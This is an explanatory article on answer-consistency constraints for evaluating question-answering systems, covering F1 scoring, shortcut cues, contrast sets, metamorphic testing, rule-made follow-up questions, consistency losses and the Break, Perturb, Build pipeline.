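# Answer-consistency constraints in question-answering evaluation: inequality and yes/no checks between paired questions

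## What an answer constraint is

Question answering is the task of replying correctly to questions put in ordinary language. Evaluators usually measure it one question at a time, comparing each reply with a recorded correct answer and counting the matches. An answer-consistency constraint instead checks whether a system's answers to two or more related questions can be true together. If a system answers "yes" to both "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" and "Is the Rhine longer than the Danube?", the evaluator can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the length of either river.

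### Gold answers and word overlap

A typical test item has a question, a context (a passage containing the information needed) and a gold answer (the answer the dataset records as correct). Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 such items for *SQuAD* from crowdworkers, who wrote questions about Wikipedia articles and marked the words that answered them. In one item, the passage explains that precipitation falls under gravity, the question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the gold answer is "gravity".

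Accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly, which leaves open how far the wording may differ from the gold answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues used two rules. Exact match gives credit only for the gold wording. The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the words in the system's answer that also occur in the gold answer, recall is the share of the gold answer's words that the system produced, and

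F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The scorer ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If an item has several gold answers, the scorer uses the best match. For example, "under gravity" scores 0.67 against the gold answer "gravity", with a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1.

F1 penalises extra words even when the answer is correct. Against the gold answer "Sweden", the reply "The country is Sweden" scores 0.50 under SQuAD's rules. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) reports a test on questions about long conversations in which changing only the answering instructions raised the same model's average F1 from 18.7% to 52.9%. With dates and numbers, F1 can give a wrong answer a high score and a correct one zero. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists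 a wrong date of birth, June 3, 1943 for 2 June 1943, that scored 0.67, and a correct population figure, "56,000" for "56000", that scored 0. Checking whether one answer is larger than another therefore requires reading both as quantities, which word overlap does not do.

More recent evaluations often use a language model to judge whether the reply means the same as the gold answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found that even a small model did this almost as reliably as a rule-based checker on mathematics questions. This improves the marking of each answer but doesn't address how the system arrived at it.

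### Shortcuts, and the contrast set as a remedy

A system can score well on single questions for reasons largely unrelated to the skill being tested. For example, DROP is a dataset of questions that require counting, sorting and arithmetic over a paragraph. The most frequent answer to its "How many...?" questions is 2, and its questions about the order of events tend to follow the order of the paragraph. A system that learned these patterns would score points without doing any arithmetic.

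Researchers have found such regularities by removing part of the input and measuring how much accuracy remains. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) gave models the passage without the question and still saw accuracy above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, an early set of artificial reading exercises. SQuAD was less vulnerable to this. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone, without the question. It was right 83% of the time on TruthfulQA v2, where guessing gives 50%, and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. They caution that not every model uses such a shortcut when it can also see the question.

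The problem persists in current language models. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all the nouns from MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Seven models that answered without first reasoning kept 36–70% of their above-chance performance. On ANLI, which was designed to exclude cues that give away the answer, the same models kept 14–29%. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions, models kept 64–89% with no evidence passage at all, most likely because they had already learned the biology. These results don't show that the models are incapable, since all eight in the study scored at least 93% on new items written without the familiar cues and with the text intact. But a score alone doesn't show how a system reached its answers, because a system that draws the conclusion and one that spots the cue can get the same score.

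Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed contrast sets as a remedy. A dataset's creators apply a perturbation to a test question, which is a small, controlled change that alters its meaning and usually its answer. The original and its perturbed versions, each with its own gold answer, form a contrast set. Because the change leaves most surface cues in place, a system that relies on them will tend to repeat its old answer even when the correct answer has changed.

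Contrast sets for DROP were made by adding reasoning steps, reversing the sense of a word ("shortest" to "longest", "later" to "earlier"), and swapping the order or the dates of events. A set scores 1 if the model answers every question in it correctly, including the original, and 0 otherwise. Contrast-set consistency is the average score over all sets.

A leading DROP model of the time scored 79.9 F1 on the original test questions but 54.2 on the perturbed ones, and it got everything right in only 39.0% of the sets. It did worst where the order of events had changed. Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four of their ten datasets, not including DROP. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, far less than the models' scores, which suggests that the models' decline wasn't simply due to harder questions.

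Contrast sets are limited by the labour needed to make them. Most perturbations took an expert one to three minutes, or roughly 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. Gardner and colleagues doubted that rules could automate this work, because a program that changes the answer to a question and records the new one must usually be able to do the task already.

### The general form

An answer constraint asks for less than a new gold answer. Somebody who changes a question often knows something about the new answer without knowing the answer itself, and that something can serve as a test. In general form:

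if relation R holds between the questions q₁, …, qₙ, then relation S must hold between their answers a₁, …, aₙ.

R describes how the questions differ, and anyone can verify it by reading them. S is the condition that the evaluator checks. An answer constraint is any S obtained this way.

Take first an inequality constraint, where S says that one number may not be smaller, or may not be larger, than another. One question asks how many more native speakers Hindi has than Kannada. Another asks how many native speakers the two languages have in total. The pair comes from Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021), in *Break, Perturb, Build*, a system that rewrites questions automatically. Whatever the census figures are, the total cannot be smaller than the difference. For two non-negative numbers x and y,

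(x + y) − |x − y| = 2 × min(x, y) ≥ 0.

The rule requires non-negative numbers. For temperatures of −5 and 10 degrees, the difference is 15 and the sum is 5, so the rule would flag correct answers about a weather report as errors.

The example of the two rivers at the start of this section illustrates a yes/no constraint. R holds when the second question swaps the two things compared, and S holds when the answers are not both "yes", though both may be "no" if the rivers are equally long.

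An answer-type constraint restricts only the type of answer. Geva and colleagues change a question about which of two galleries opened first into one about how many years apart they opened. The new answer must be a number (a Numeric constraint), so the name of a gallery fails. If the new question were whether both galleries opened in the same year, the answer would have to be yes or no (a Boolean constraint). This is the weakest sort of check because a wrong number still passes.

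### With and without an answer key

Suppose a match report gives the scores of two teams as 30 and 12, so the margin is 18 points and the combined total is 42. An evaluator applying the rule "the total may not be smaller than the margin" has to decide which margin to use.

Suppose one question asks for a total and the other for a margin, and the gold answer for the margin is 18. A gold-anchored constraint requires the model's total to be at least 18, while an answer-to-answer constraint requires it to be at least as large as the model's own answer for the margin. The same pair of answers can satisfy one constraint and violate the other.

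| Model's margin | Model's total | Gold-anchored: total ≥ 18 | Answer-to-answer: total ≥ model's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15 | broken | broken |
| 10 | 15 | broken | met |
| 50 | 42 | met | broken |
| 18 | 40 | met | met |

A model that answers 10 for the margin and 15 for the total gets both wrong, but the answers are consistent with each other, so only a comparison with the gold margin reveals the errors. A model that answers 50 for the margin and 42 for the total gets only the total right. The gold-anchored check passes it because that check uses only the model's total, but comparing the two answers reveals the mistake, since the margin can't be larger than the total.

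The gold-anchored form makes it easier to tell which answer is wrong. If the gold margin is right and the model's total is below it, the total is wrong. A broken answer-to-answer constraint shows only that at least one of the two answers is wrong.

But the gold-anchored form needs a key. It saves the evaluator the second gold answer and still requires the first, so it can extend an existing dataset and cannot do without one. An answer-to-answer constraint requires only the two questions and the two replies. It therefore works on questions that nobody has labelled, and on questions about the future, for which no correct answer exists yet. (Answer-type constraints stand outside this division. They compare the reply with no other answer, and so they need no key either.)

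### Necessary, not sufficient

In the last row of the table, the model correctly gives the margin as 18 but gives the total as 40, when 30 and 12 make 42. The constraint still holds in both forms because 40 is not smaller than 18. Totals of 19 or a million would also be wrong and would also pass. Among non-negative whole numbers, the constraint excludes only those from 0 to 17.

How many errors a constraint of this kind can catch depends on the underlying numbers. By the formula above, the gap between the bound and the true total is twice the smaller number, here 24. If the scores had been 30 and 1, the bound would be 29 and the true total 31, which is a fairly tight check. If they had been 30 and 30, the bound would be 0 and the gold-anchored constraint would not exclude any total. A high pass rate can therefore come from good answers or from loose bounds, and an evaluator should check which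 before treating it as evidence of good answers.

Meeting a constraint is necessary but not sufficient for a set of answers to be correct. Contrast sets have a milder form of this limit. Gardner and colleagues wrote that theirs have only negative predictive power: a failure shows that a model has not mastered the distinction under test, but a pass cannot confirm that it has, because no set covers every possible variation.

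Consistent errors are common in practice. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, put financial questions to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in several versions, most of which should have left the answer unchanged, such as paraphrases and reordered options. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% came with high agreement across the versions, so a consistency filter would have approved them. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. Agreement was still a useful signal, since by their counts about 6% of the high-agreement answers were wrong, against about 34% of the rest. Requiring identical answers is stricter than requiring an inequality to hold, so there is little reason to expect an inequality check to catch stable mistakes that pass the stricter test.

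### The same idea in software testing

Software engineers arrived at this kind of check much earlier, because they often face programs whose correct output is hard to work out. They call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever decides if an output is right. Their counterpart of an answer constraint is the metamorphic relation, a property requiring that whenever several inputs to a program stand in one stated relation, their outputs stand in another. A tester who finds inputs that satisfy the first relation and outputs that break the second has found a fault, without knowing the right output for any of the inputs.

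The method goes back to *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998). One of the paper's examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. For a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, so the tester runs the program again with the ends swapped and compares the lengths of the two routes. The paper also explains that an output rejected by an earlier technique, the program checker, is definitely wrong, but an output it accepts may still be wrong.

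*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models, and it too defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition. The method is attractive largely because it saves labelling work. A tester writes a relation once and can then apply it to millions of inputs, whereas gold answers would need a human label for each input (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*).

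Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the relation as Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ, meaning that an input relation implies an output relation. Rᵢ and Rₒ correspond to the R and S of an answer constraint. They collected 191 such relations from the literature. Many require the output to stay the same after a typing error, a synonym or a paraphrase is introduced. Others are closer to the constraints described here because they require a different answer when "before" is changed to "after", or the opposite relation when two entities are swapped.

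In one study, researchers tested 36 of the relations on three models from before 2025 and found violations in 18% of tests on average. They checked 937 of the violations by hand, and only about 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms came from ambiguous language. A broken constraint proves an error only if the relation R truly holds between the questions, and if an automatic paraphrase shifts the meaning, two different answers can both be correct.

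## Follow-up questions built by rule from one answer

Early systems for generating answer constraints started from a single question and its gold answer, then derived what else had to be true. If the answer to "What color is the rose?" is "red", the answer to "Is the rose red?" must be "yes". Such a constraint is tighter than an inequality because it fixes the second answer. The two systems described here date from 2019 and 2020. The scores of the models they tested are out of date, but their training experiments are still relevant to current attempts to make models consistent.

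### Three yes/no questions from one answer

In *Are Red Roses Red?*, Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019) wrote rules for SQuAD, the Wikipedia questions described earlier, and for VQA (Visual Question Answering), a dataset that pairs photographs with short questions and answers.

For VQA, a dependency parser first finds the question's main verb, subject and object. The rules then combine the question and answer into a statement and move or add an auxiliary verb to make it a yes/no question. For example, "Who painted the wall?" with the answer "man" becomes "Did the man paint the wall?" A simple statistical language model smooths the wording, for instance by adding a missing "the".

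There are three kinds of follow-up. The examples below all use one photograph, paired with the question "What room is this?" and the answer "bathroom".

| Kind | Follow-up | Required answer | Share of VQA questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical equivalence | Is this a bathroom? | yes | 56.8% |
| Necessary condition | Is there a bathroom in the picture? | yes | 50.2% |
| Mutual exclusion | Is this a kitchen? | no | 34.6% |

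The rules produced at least one follow-up for 67.3% of the questions. Mutual exclusion follow-ups are the hardest to generate because they need a plausible wrong answer. The system looked for one in WordNet, a database of word meanings, taking either an antonym of the correct answer or another member of the same category (kitchens and bathrooms, for example, are both rooms). When the correct answer was a number n, the system used n+1 as the wrong answer.

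A model correctly counted 1 bird in a photograph. It then contradicted that count by answering "no" to "Is there 1 bird?", "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" and "no" to "Are there any birds?" The last two answers also contradict each other.

SQuAD answers have to be stretches of text from the passage, so yes/no questions don't suit it. Instead, the system turned a question and its answer into a statement, such as "Zhenjin died in 1285", and asked about another part of the statement: the subject, the object, an adjective or a prepositional phrase. One model correctly gave 1285 as the year Zhenjin died, but answered "Kublai" when asked who died in 1285. The passage mentions both men in the same sentence. These rules covered 73.2% of the SQuAD questions.

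### Checking that the follow-ups follow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the second answer follows from the first. They showed crowdworkers a question and its gold answer, without the image or passage, and asked them the follow-up. Workers could decline to answer. The test also included control questions from the dataset about the same image or passage that had no logical link to the first question. For example, someone who knows only that a picture contains four zebras can say whether it contains any zebras, but can only guess whether the scene is in the wild.

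Workers answered 99% of the VQA follow-ups and 95% of the SQuAD ones, compared with 13% and 4% of the controls. Their answers to the follow-ups were right 97% of the time on both datasets. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 96% of the VQA follow-ups and 92% of the SQuAD ones were valid, though the sample was only 100 per dataset. The models failed 25–29% of follow-ups, so invalid questions could explain only a minority of the failures.

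Workers rated the follow-ups almost as grammatical and natural as the original questions on average, but a random sample included awkward ones such as "Is this an unchristian home?" and "An example of what is Vicodin?" A model could answer either question wrongly because of its wording, even if its other answers about the home or the drug were consistent.

### The n+1 test

Ribeiro and colleagues scored a model only on follow-ups to questions it had already answered correctly. The model's first answer therefore matches the gold answer, so the gold-anchored and answer-to-answer forms of the constraint are the same. A later section discusses the effects of this choice of denominator.

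The three VQA models were consistent on 72.5–75.0% of follow-ups, and the four SQuAD models on 70.9–72.9%. The SQuAD scoring was lenient, since any overlap with the implied answer counted as consistent.

The VQA average combines very different scores for different kinds of question. The models got 87.3–92.0% of necessary conditions and 73.1–81.2% of logical equivalences right, but only 42.3–50.4% of mutual exclusions. The correct answer to the first two kinds is nearly always "yes", while the correct answer to a mutual exclusion is "no". A model that always said "yes" would therefore get nearly all of the first two kinds right and every mutual exclusion wrong, and the models' actual scores were skewed in the same direction.

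The models failed most strikingly on counting. After a model correctly counted n objects, the follow-up question was whether there were n+1. The models were consistent in 35.3%, 32.2% and 22.4% of these cases, while random guessing would have scored 50%. The model with a component built for counting scored lowest.

Ribeiro and colleagues traced this to the training data. Numbers appeared in 12.3% of VQA's answers but in only 0.3% of its questions, so the models had probably learned to produce numbers without learning to reason about a number in the question. This would also explain why they did worse than chance, since a model that ignores the number would treat "Are there 2 birds?" as asking whether there are birds, and the right answer to that is "yes".

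*Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to a range of numbers. The experiment gave Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images and text, a picture and asked whether the picture contained K objects, for every K from 0 to 100. Only one value of K can be right. In simple scenes, the model answered "yes" to a narrow run of neighbouring numbers, but when objects were crowded or partly hidden, the run became wide and unstable. The model's answers therefore do depend on the number in the question, but its count is imprecise. It could still fail an n+1 test, though for a different reason from the 2019 models.

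### Opposites and chains

In *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, Asai and Hajishirzi (2020) concentrated on comparisons and causes, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues derived follow-ups from almost any question. They used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and three datasets. HotpotQA includes questions that compare two things described in separate paragraphs. QuaRel questions ask which of two options has more or less of some quality. WIQA questions accompany a description of a process and ask whether a change would increase something, decrease it, or have no effect on it.

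Their symmetric rule says that reversing the sense of a question must reverse the answer. If the sun would appear larger from Mercury than from Earth, the answer to "Which planet would the sun appear smaller?" must be Earth. In symbols,

(q, c, a) → (q_sym, c, a_sym),

where q is the question, c the context, a the model's answer, q_sym the reversed question and a_sym the opposite answer. (Exchanging the two things compared, as with the Danube and the Rhine, is a different operation, and a later section covers how current models handle it.)

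To generate reversed questions, annotators picked words that express a direction from the most frequent verbs and adjectives in the training data and wrote an opposite for each. This gave 64 pairs, including more/less, earlier/later and heat up/cool down. Templates also added or removed "not", so that "which one is owned by Time Inc?" became "which one is not owned by Time Inc?" When a question has two candidate answers, the new gold answer is the other candidate. In WIQA, reversing only the cause or only the effect changes "more" to "less", reversing both leaves the answer unchanged, and "no effect" never changes.

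The rule for WIQA assumes that opposite causes have opposite effects, which isn't always true. For example, both too much and too little water can kill a plant.

The transitive rule joins two questions when the effect in one is the cause in the other. For example, if a tsunami makes wood more moist, and moister wood weathers more, then a tsunami must lead to more weathering. The system built such a chain only when the answer to the first question was "more", and it gave the new question the same answer as the second.

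### What training on the pairs did

Asai and Hajishirzi added the generated questions to the training data (data augmentation). They then measured the answer-to-answer violation rate, the percentage of examples on which the model's predictions broke a symmetric or transitive rule. In another version, they also trained with a consistency loss, explained below.

| Dataset | Violation rate, ordinary training | With augmented data | With augmented data and consistency loss |
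|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65.2% | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| QuaRel | 19.2% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
| WIQA | 12.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |

The 65.2% violation rate for HotpotQA is worse than chance, since choosing at random between the two candidates would break the symmetric rule only half the time. RoBERTa tended to give the same answer to a question and its opposite. For example, it chose rhodotypos both when asked whether corokia or rhodotypos was native to Asia and when asked which of the two was not. Asai and Hajishirzi concluded that the model was matching the words "native to" with the passage. HotpotQA's original training data contained no pairs that required consistency, and adding 3,538 generated questions to the roughly 90,000 originals removed most of the violations.

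With the full method, accuracy also rose, from 77.5% to 78.5% on WIQA and from 80.0% to 85.0% on QuaRel. The gains were larger when labelled data was scarce. With a fifth of the usual training examples, accuracy on development questions rose by about 13 points on WIQA and 14 on QuaRel.

Some of this improvement could have come from having more training data, so the experiment included a comparison in which the extra questions were ordinary paraphrases. On WIQA, paraphrases did not improve consistency; the violation rate was 12.3% with them and 12.0% without them. On QuaRel, they lowered the rate from 19.2% to 14.5%, nearly as far as the logical pairs did, so much of the benefit on that dataset may have come from the additional data.

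### The consistency loss

A model learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a number called the loss. The usual task loss rises as the model assigns less probability to the gold answer. Asai and Hajishirzi added two terms that compare the model's answers with each other:

L = L_task + λ_sym L_sym + λ_trans L_trans.

The weights λ set how much consistency counts relative to accuracy. The symmetric term is

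L_sym = | log P(a | q, c) − log P(a_sym | q_sym, c) |,

where P is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and a and a_sym are now the gold answers to the two questions. Suppose the model gives Mercury a probability of 0.9 on the "larger" question but gives Earth only 0.3 on the "smaller" one. With natural logarithms, the loss is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10. If both probabilities are 0.9, it is zero.

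The symmetric term is also zero if both probabilities are 0.1. The model then favours Earth on the first question and Mercury on the second, so its answers are consistent but both wrong. Because the symmetric term doesn't penalise this, only the task loss moves the model towards the gold answers. The comparison also means little while the model is still mostly guessing, so Asai and Hajishirzi set the weights λ to zero early in training.

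For a chain of three questions, the transitive term is

L_trans = | log P(a₁ | q₁, c) + log P(a₂ | q₂, c) − log P(a_trans | q_trans, c) |.

Because adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, a model that assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the two links has zero loss only if it assigns exactly 0.72 to the conclusion. This is stricter than the rule, which requires only that the conclusion be at least as probable as the two links together. A tsunami could also increase weathering in other ways, so a model that assigned 0.95 to the conclusion would be consistent but would still have a loss of 0.28.

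The loss contributed less than the augmented data. On WIQA, the only one of the three datasets whose original training data contained suitable pairs, the loss alone reduced violations from 12.0% to 11.4%, while the augmented data alone reduced them to 6.0%. Adding the loss to the augmented data reduced violations by another three points on QuaRel, but on HotpotQA it slightly increased them and lowered F1 from 78.0 to 76.9.

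The same design has since become a general proposal. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training language models to maximise

L(θ) + λ E[φ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L is an ordinary training objective written so that higher is better, and E[φ] is the average of a consistency score φ. The score is 0 when the answers to related questions stand in the required relation and −1 when they don't. They keep the ordinary objective for the reason seen above: a model can satisfy a consistency score with useless answers, for instance by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself.

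### Consistency, or only the rules?

The drop from 65.2% to 6.3% doesn't show that RoBERTa had learned to be consistent in general, because it could have learned only the patterns used to make the training pairs. Asai and Hajishirzi describe only one method of making pairs, so the test pairs presumably came from the same 64 antonyms and "not" templates.

Ribeiro and colleagues had a better test. They too added follow-ups to the training data, one for each question where the rules could produce one, and consistency on unseen rule-made follow-ups rose to 94–95% for all three VQA models. But they also asked crowdworkers, who saw the question and answer but not the image or passage, to write follow-ups. The crowdworkers wrote 3,277 questions for VQA and 1,027 for SQuAD. Some resembled the rule-made ones, while others used negations, comparatives, number words such as "one", or common sense, such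 as asking whether double-decker buses have two levels.

On the worker-written questions, the VQA models improved by an average of 3.9 points, compared with 21.1 points on the rule-made ones. The SQuAD models gained just over 2 points, compared with about 8, and one of the four didn't improve at all. So most of the improvement was specific to the rules, though some carried over. It is hard to say how much of the carryover reflects new kinds of implication, because the worker-written set also contained kinds the rules already covered.

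The gap is likely due in part to cues that the rules themselves introduce. A follow-up of the form "Is there a … in the picture?" takes its noun from the gold answer, so the correct reply is nearly always "yes", and a model can learn to give it without using the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves warned that augmentation may add new biases and can't cover every implication or every way of phrasing one.

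Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *IQ-VQA*, repeated the comparison with a much larger set of 30,963 human-written questions. They trained three VQA models on Ribeiro's rule-made follow-ups, using a second network that generated new ones during training. Performance on the human-written questions rose by about 7 points, nearly twice the gain in the earlier study. However, these annotators had written only the same three kinds of follow-up, so the models had mainly become better at handling the same relations in different words. Goel and colleagues noted that the rule-made questions were less diverse than human ones. Simply adding the rule-made questions to the training data worked almost as well as their more elaborate method.

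In *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019) built sets of related questions about the same image, some from templates and some written by people. The human-written questions required common sense. For example, one pair was about whether a pizza is vegetarian and whether it has pepperoni on it. Training on both types raised the share of template-made sets that a model answered entirely correctly, but the share for human-written sets fell slightly.

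| Study and test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, VQA, rule-made | 72.4–75.0% | 94.1–95.0% |
| Same study, VQA, worker-written | 72.3–73.8% | 75.6–77.9% |
| Same study, SQuAD, rule-made | 70.9–72.9% | 79.1–81.5% |
| Same study, SQuAD, worker-written | 66.5–70.7% | 68.1–73.9% |
| Goel and colleagues, VQA, rule-made | 65.3–70.0% | 88.1–89.6% |
| Same study, VQA, human-written, same three kinds | 66.6–70.9% | 74.4–76.6% |
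| Ray and colleagues, template-made, whole sets | 36.3% | 54.7% |
| Same study, human-written common sense, whole sets | 26.1% | 24.7% |

Training on the human-written sets alone raised the score only to 26.4%, so the result in the last row isn't necessarily due to the rules. The model may have lacked the knowledge these questions required, or enough examples to learn it.

Negation shows the same limit in a simpler setting. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) describes training BERT, another early language model, on artificial facts containing opposites such as "fast" and "not slow". BERT learned which words were paired as opposites but did not learn a general concept of negation. Present-day models mostly handle simple negation. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that the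 models they tested in April 2026 answered both a question and its plain negation correctly 92–99% of the time. In question families built around stacked negations, GPT-5.4 got every version right only 50% of the time without extended reasoning, and 94% of the time with it. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that smaller open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, still frequently fail on logical constraints, and that the larger ones weren't always more consistent.

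Other experiments had more encouraging results on unfamiliar material. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) studies models that reject their own answers when asked to check them. Training a model on cases where its answer and its check agreed improved agreement by 15% on average in three tests on unfamiliar material, including a writing task in new styles. In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), a loss based on logical rules raised consistency for entities that had not appeared in training. The training method can matter as much as the data. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) reports that training on paraphrases from one dataset improved consistency on three others when the whole model was updated, but not reliably with LoRA, which trains only a small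 set of added parameters.

Even these successes mostly extend one relation to new subjects. The same is true of *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that judge whether an AI system's reply breaks any of 57 rules. A judge that finds a violation when shown one rule alone should also find one when shown the full list, but often doesn't. Training Gemma-4-31B on this relation cut its inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5% on new scenarios. The model didn't achieve this by giving the same verdict every time, and it changed only 3.7% of its judgments on single rules. Pres and colleagues suggest that training on consistency may generalise to relations left out of training, much as models trained to follow some instructions learn to follow others. Testing this would require entirely new kinds of implication.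 Among these experiments, the worker-written questions of 2019 come closest to such a test, and the gains on them were the smallest.

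## How Break, Perturb, Build derives constraints from a changed question

The follow-up questions of 2019 and 2020 came from editing a question's wording, such as moving a verb or swapping a word for its opposite. That works only when the new question looks much like the old one. "Which gallery opened first?" and "How many years apart did they open?" depend on the same two dates, but a program that edits wording would have to replace nearly the whole sentence. In *Break, Perturb, Build*, Geva and colleagues instead write out the steps needed to answer a question and change one of them. A language model then turns the changed list back into a question.

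### Writing a question as steps

*Break It Down* (Wolfson, Geva and colleagues, 2020) introduced the notation for these steps, called Question Decomposition Meaning Representation (QDMR). A decomposition is a numbered list of short phrases in plain language. A phrase can refer to the result of an earlier step, so "#1" stands for whatever step 1 returned. The last step returns the answer to the whole question.

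Each step performs one of 13 operations, many of them familiar from database queries, such as selecting a group, filtering it, counting its members or sorting it. The two that matter most for constraints are Arithmetic, which takes two numbers and returns a number, and Boolean, which checks whether a relation holds between two things and returns true or false.

The steps don't specify where the information comes from. *Break*, the Allen Institute for AI's short introduction to the notation, gives the example of naming the political parties of the most densely populated country. A database could supply the country, and a system that reads text could then supply the parties.

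QDMR has to be regular enough for a program to find the step it should change, so Wolfson and colleagues restricted its vocabulary. The 64 crowdworkers who wrote the decompositions could use only words from the question and their inflections, 66 function words such as "if" and "for each", and references to earlier steps. Templates could then identify the operation in every step of 99.5% of the decompositions. The resulting dataset, Break, covers 83,978 questions from ten sources, and experts judged 97.4% of a sample of 500 decompositions correct.

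Some of these decompositions are "high-level", meaning they merge small steps. For example, the single step "Return the birthdate of Jane" replaces one step that finds Jane and another that finds her birthdate. This is usually safer for questions about text, because a model can make an error at each step it has to answer separately. *Break, Perturb, Build* uses the high-level form.

### One question through the four stages

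This report began with the question "How many more native Hindi speakers are there compared to native Kannada speakers?" If the passage gives figures from India's 2011 census, rounded to 528 million for Hindi and 44 million for Kannada, the gold answer is 484 million.

In the first stage, a model parses the question into QDMR. For this, Geva and colleagues trained BART, a text-generation model, on about 23,800 pairs of questions and high-level decompositions. In the second stage, a rule changes the decomposition, here by replacing the difference in step 5 with a sum.

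| Step | Original | Changed | Result with these figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | native Hindi speakers | same | a group of people |
| 2 | native Kannada speakers | same | a group of people |
| 3 | number of #1 | same | 528 million |
| 4 | number of #2 | same | 44 million |
| 5 | difference of #3 and #4 | sum of #3 and #4 | 484 million originally, 572 million after the change |

In the third stage, a second BART model, trained on the same pairs in the opposite direction, generates a question from the changed steps. The new question asks for the total number of speakers of the two languages.

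This stage is weak when a changed decomposition is unlike anything in the training data. DROP, for example, has no yes/no questions, so the model had never seen how to phrase one about a DROP passage. Geva and colleagues therefore used four text patterns to make 4,315 extra training pairs. The patterns are crude, and one turns a question about how many interceptions a quarterback threw into "If Matt Hasselbeck throw less than 23 interceptions?" Some of the finished questions also begin with "If" where a person would write "Did" or "Is".

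In the fourth stage, a program works out the new answer. It looks in the passage for two numbers that differ by 484 million, the gold answer to the original question. It finds 528 million and 44 million and adds them to get 572 million. If it can't find the two numbers, it uses the constraint "≥ 484 million", because the new answer can't be smaller than the original one.

### What the old answer reveals about the new one

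Geva and colleagues wrote rules for six kinds of change, and the gold answer to the original question is much more informative for some than for others.

| Perturbation | What it changes | What follows from the original gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| AppendBool | Adds a yes/no comparison with a chosen number | The exact answer |
| ReplaceComp | Swaps "highest" and "lowest" | The exact answer: the other of two candidates |
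| ReplaceBool | Turns "are both true?" into "are neither true?" | "No", if the original answer was "yes" |
| ReplaceArith | Swaps a sum and a difference | A lower or upper bound |
| ChangeLast | Makes the last step a calculation or a yes/no check | Usually only the type of answer |
| PruneStep | Removes a step | No general rule |

When the gold answer is not enough, the pipeline tries to answer the new question step by step. A model trained on SQuAD and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, handles the steps that require reading the passage, and ordinary code does the arithmetic and comparisons. Suppose the new question asks how many years apart two galleries opened. If the model finds 1998 and 2003 in the passage, the code returns 5. If the model returns a city instead of one of the dates, the pipeline discards the example because subtraction requires two numbers or dates. It also discards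 answers of more than eight words and operations that had often produced errors.

These filters can't detect a plausible wrong number. If the model misread 1998 as 1989, the program would record 14 as the correct answer, and a system that correctly answered 5 would be marked wrong. The step-by-step method supplied only 5.8% of the new answers for DROP but 61.8% for HotpotQA. A constraint avoids such errors because it doesn't depend on the intermediate dates, although the model must still parse the question correctly and write a new one that matches the changed steps.

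### AppendBool: a threshold near a known number

AppendBool applies to any question with a numeric answer and adds a final step that compares the answer with a threshold. For example, a question about how many teams a league started with becomes one about whether it started with more than two. Because so many questions qualify, this change produced 56,205 of the 61,231 examples with exact answers that the pipeline generated from DROP.

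Let a be the gold answer. The program draws a threshold v from a + k, a − k, a/k and a × k, where k is 1, 2 or 3. If the gold answer is 6 touchdowns, the candidates are:

| Formula | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + k | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| a − k | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| a/k | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| a × k | 6 | 12 | 18 |

It then combines the threshold with one of five comparisons: >, <, ≥, ≤ or ≠. With v = 4 and the comparison ">", the new question asks whether there were more than 4 touchdowns. The program already has both numbers, so it evaluates 6 > 4 and records "yes". With v = 8 it would record "no". It never needs to find the touchdowns in the passage, and the result is a new gold answer, with no need for a looser constraint. (Using the gold answer also makes AppendBool an exception among the six, since the other changes require only the question.)

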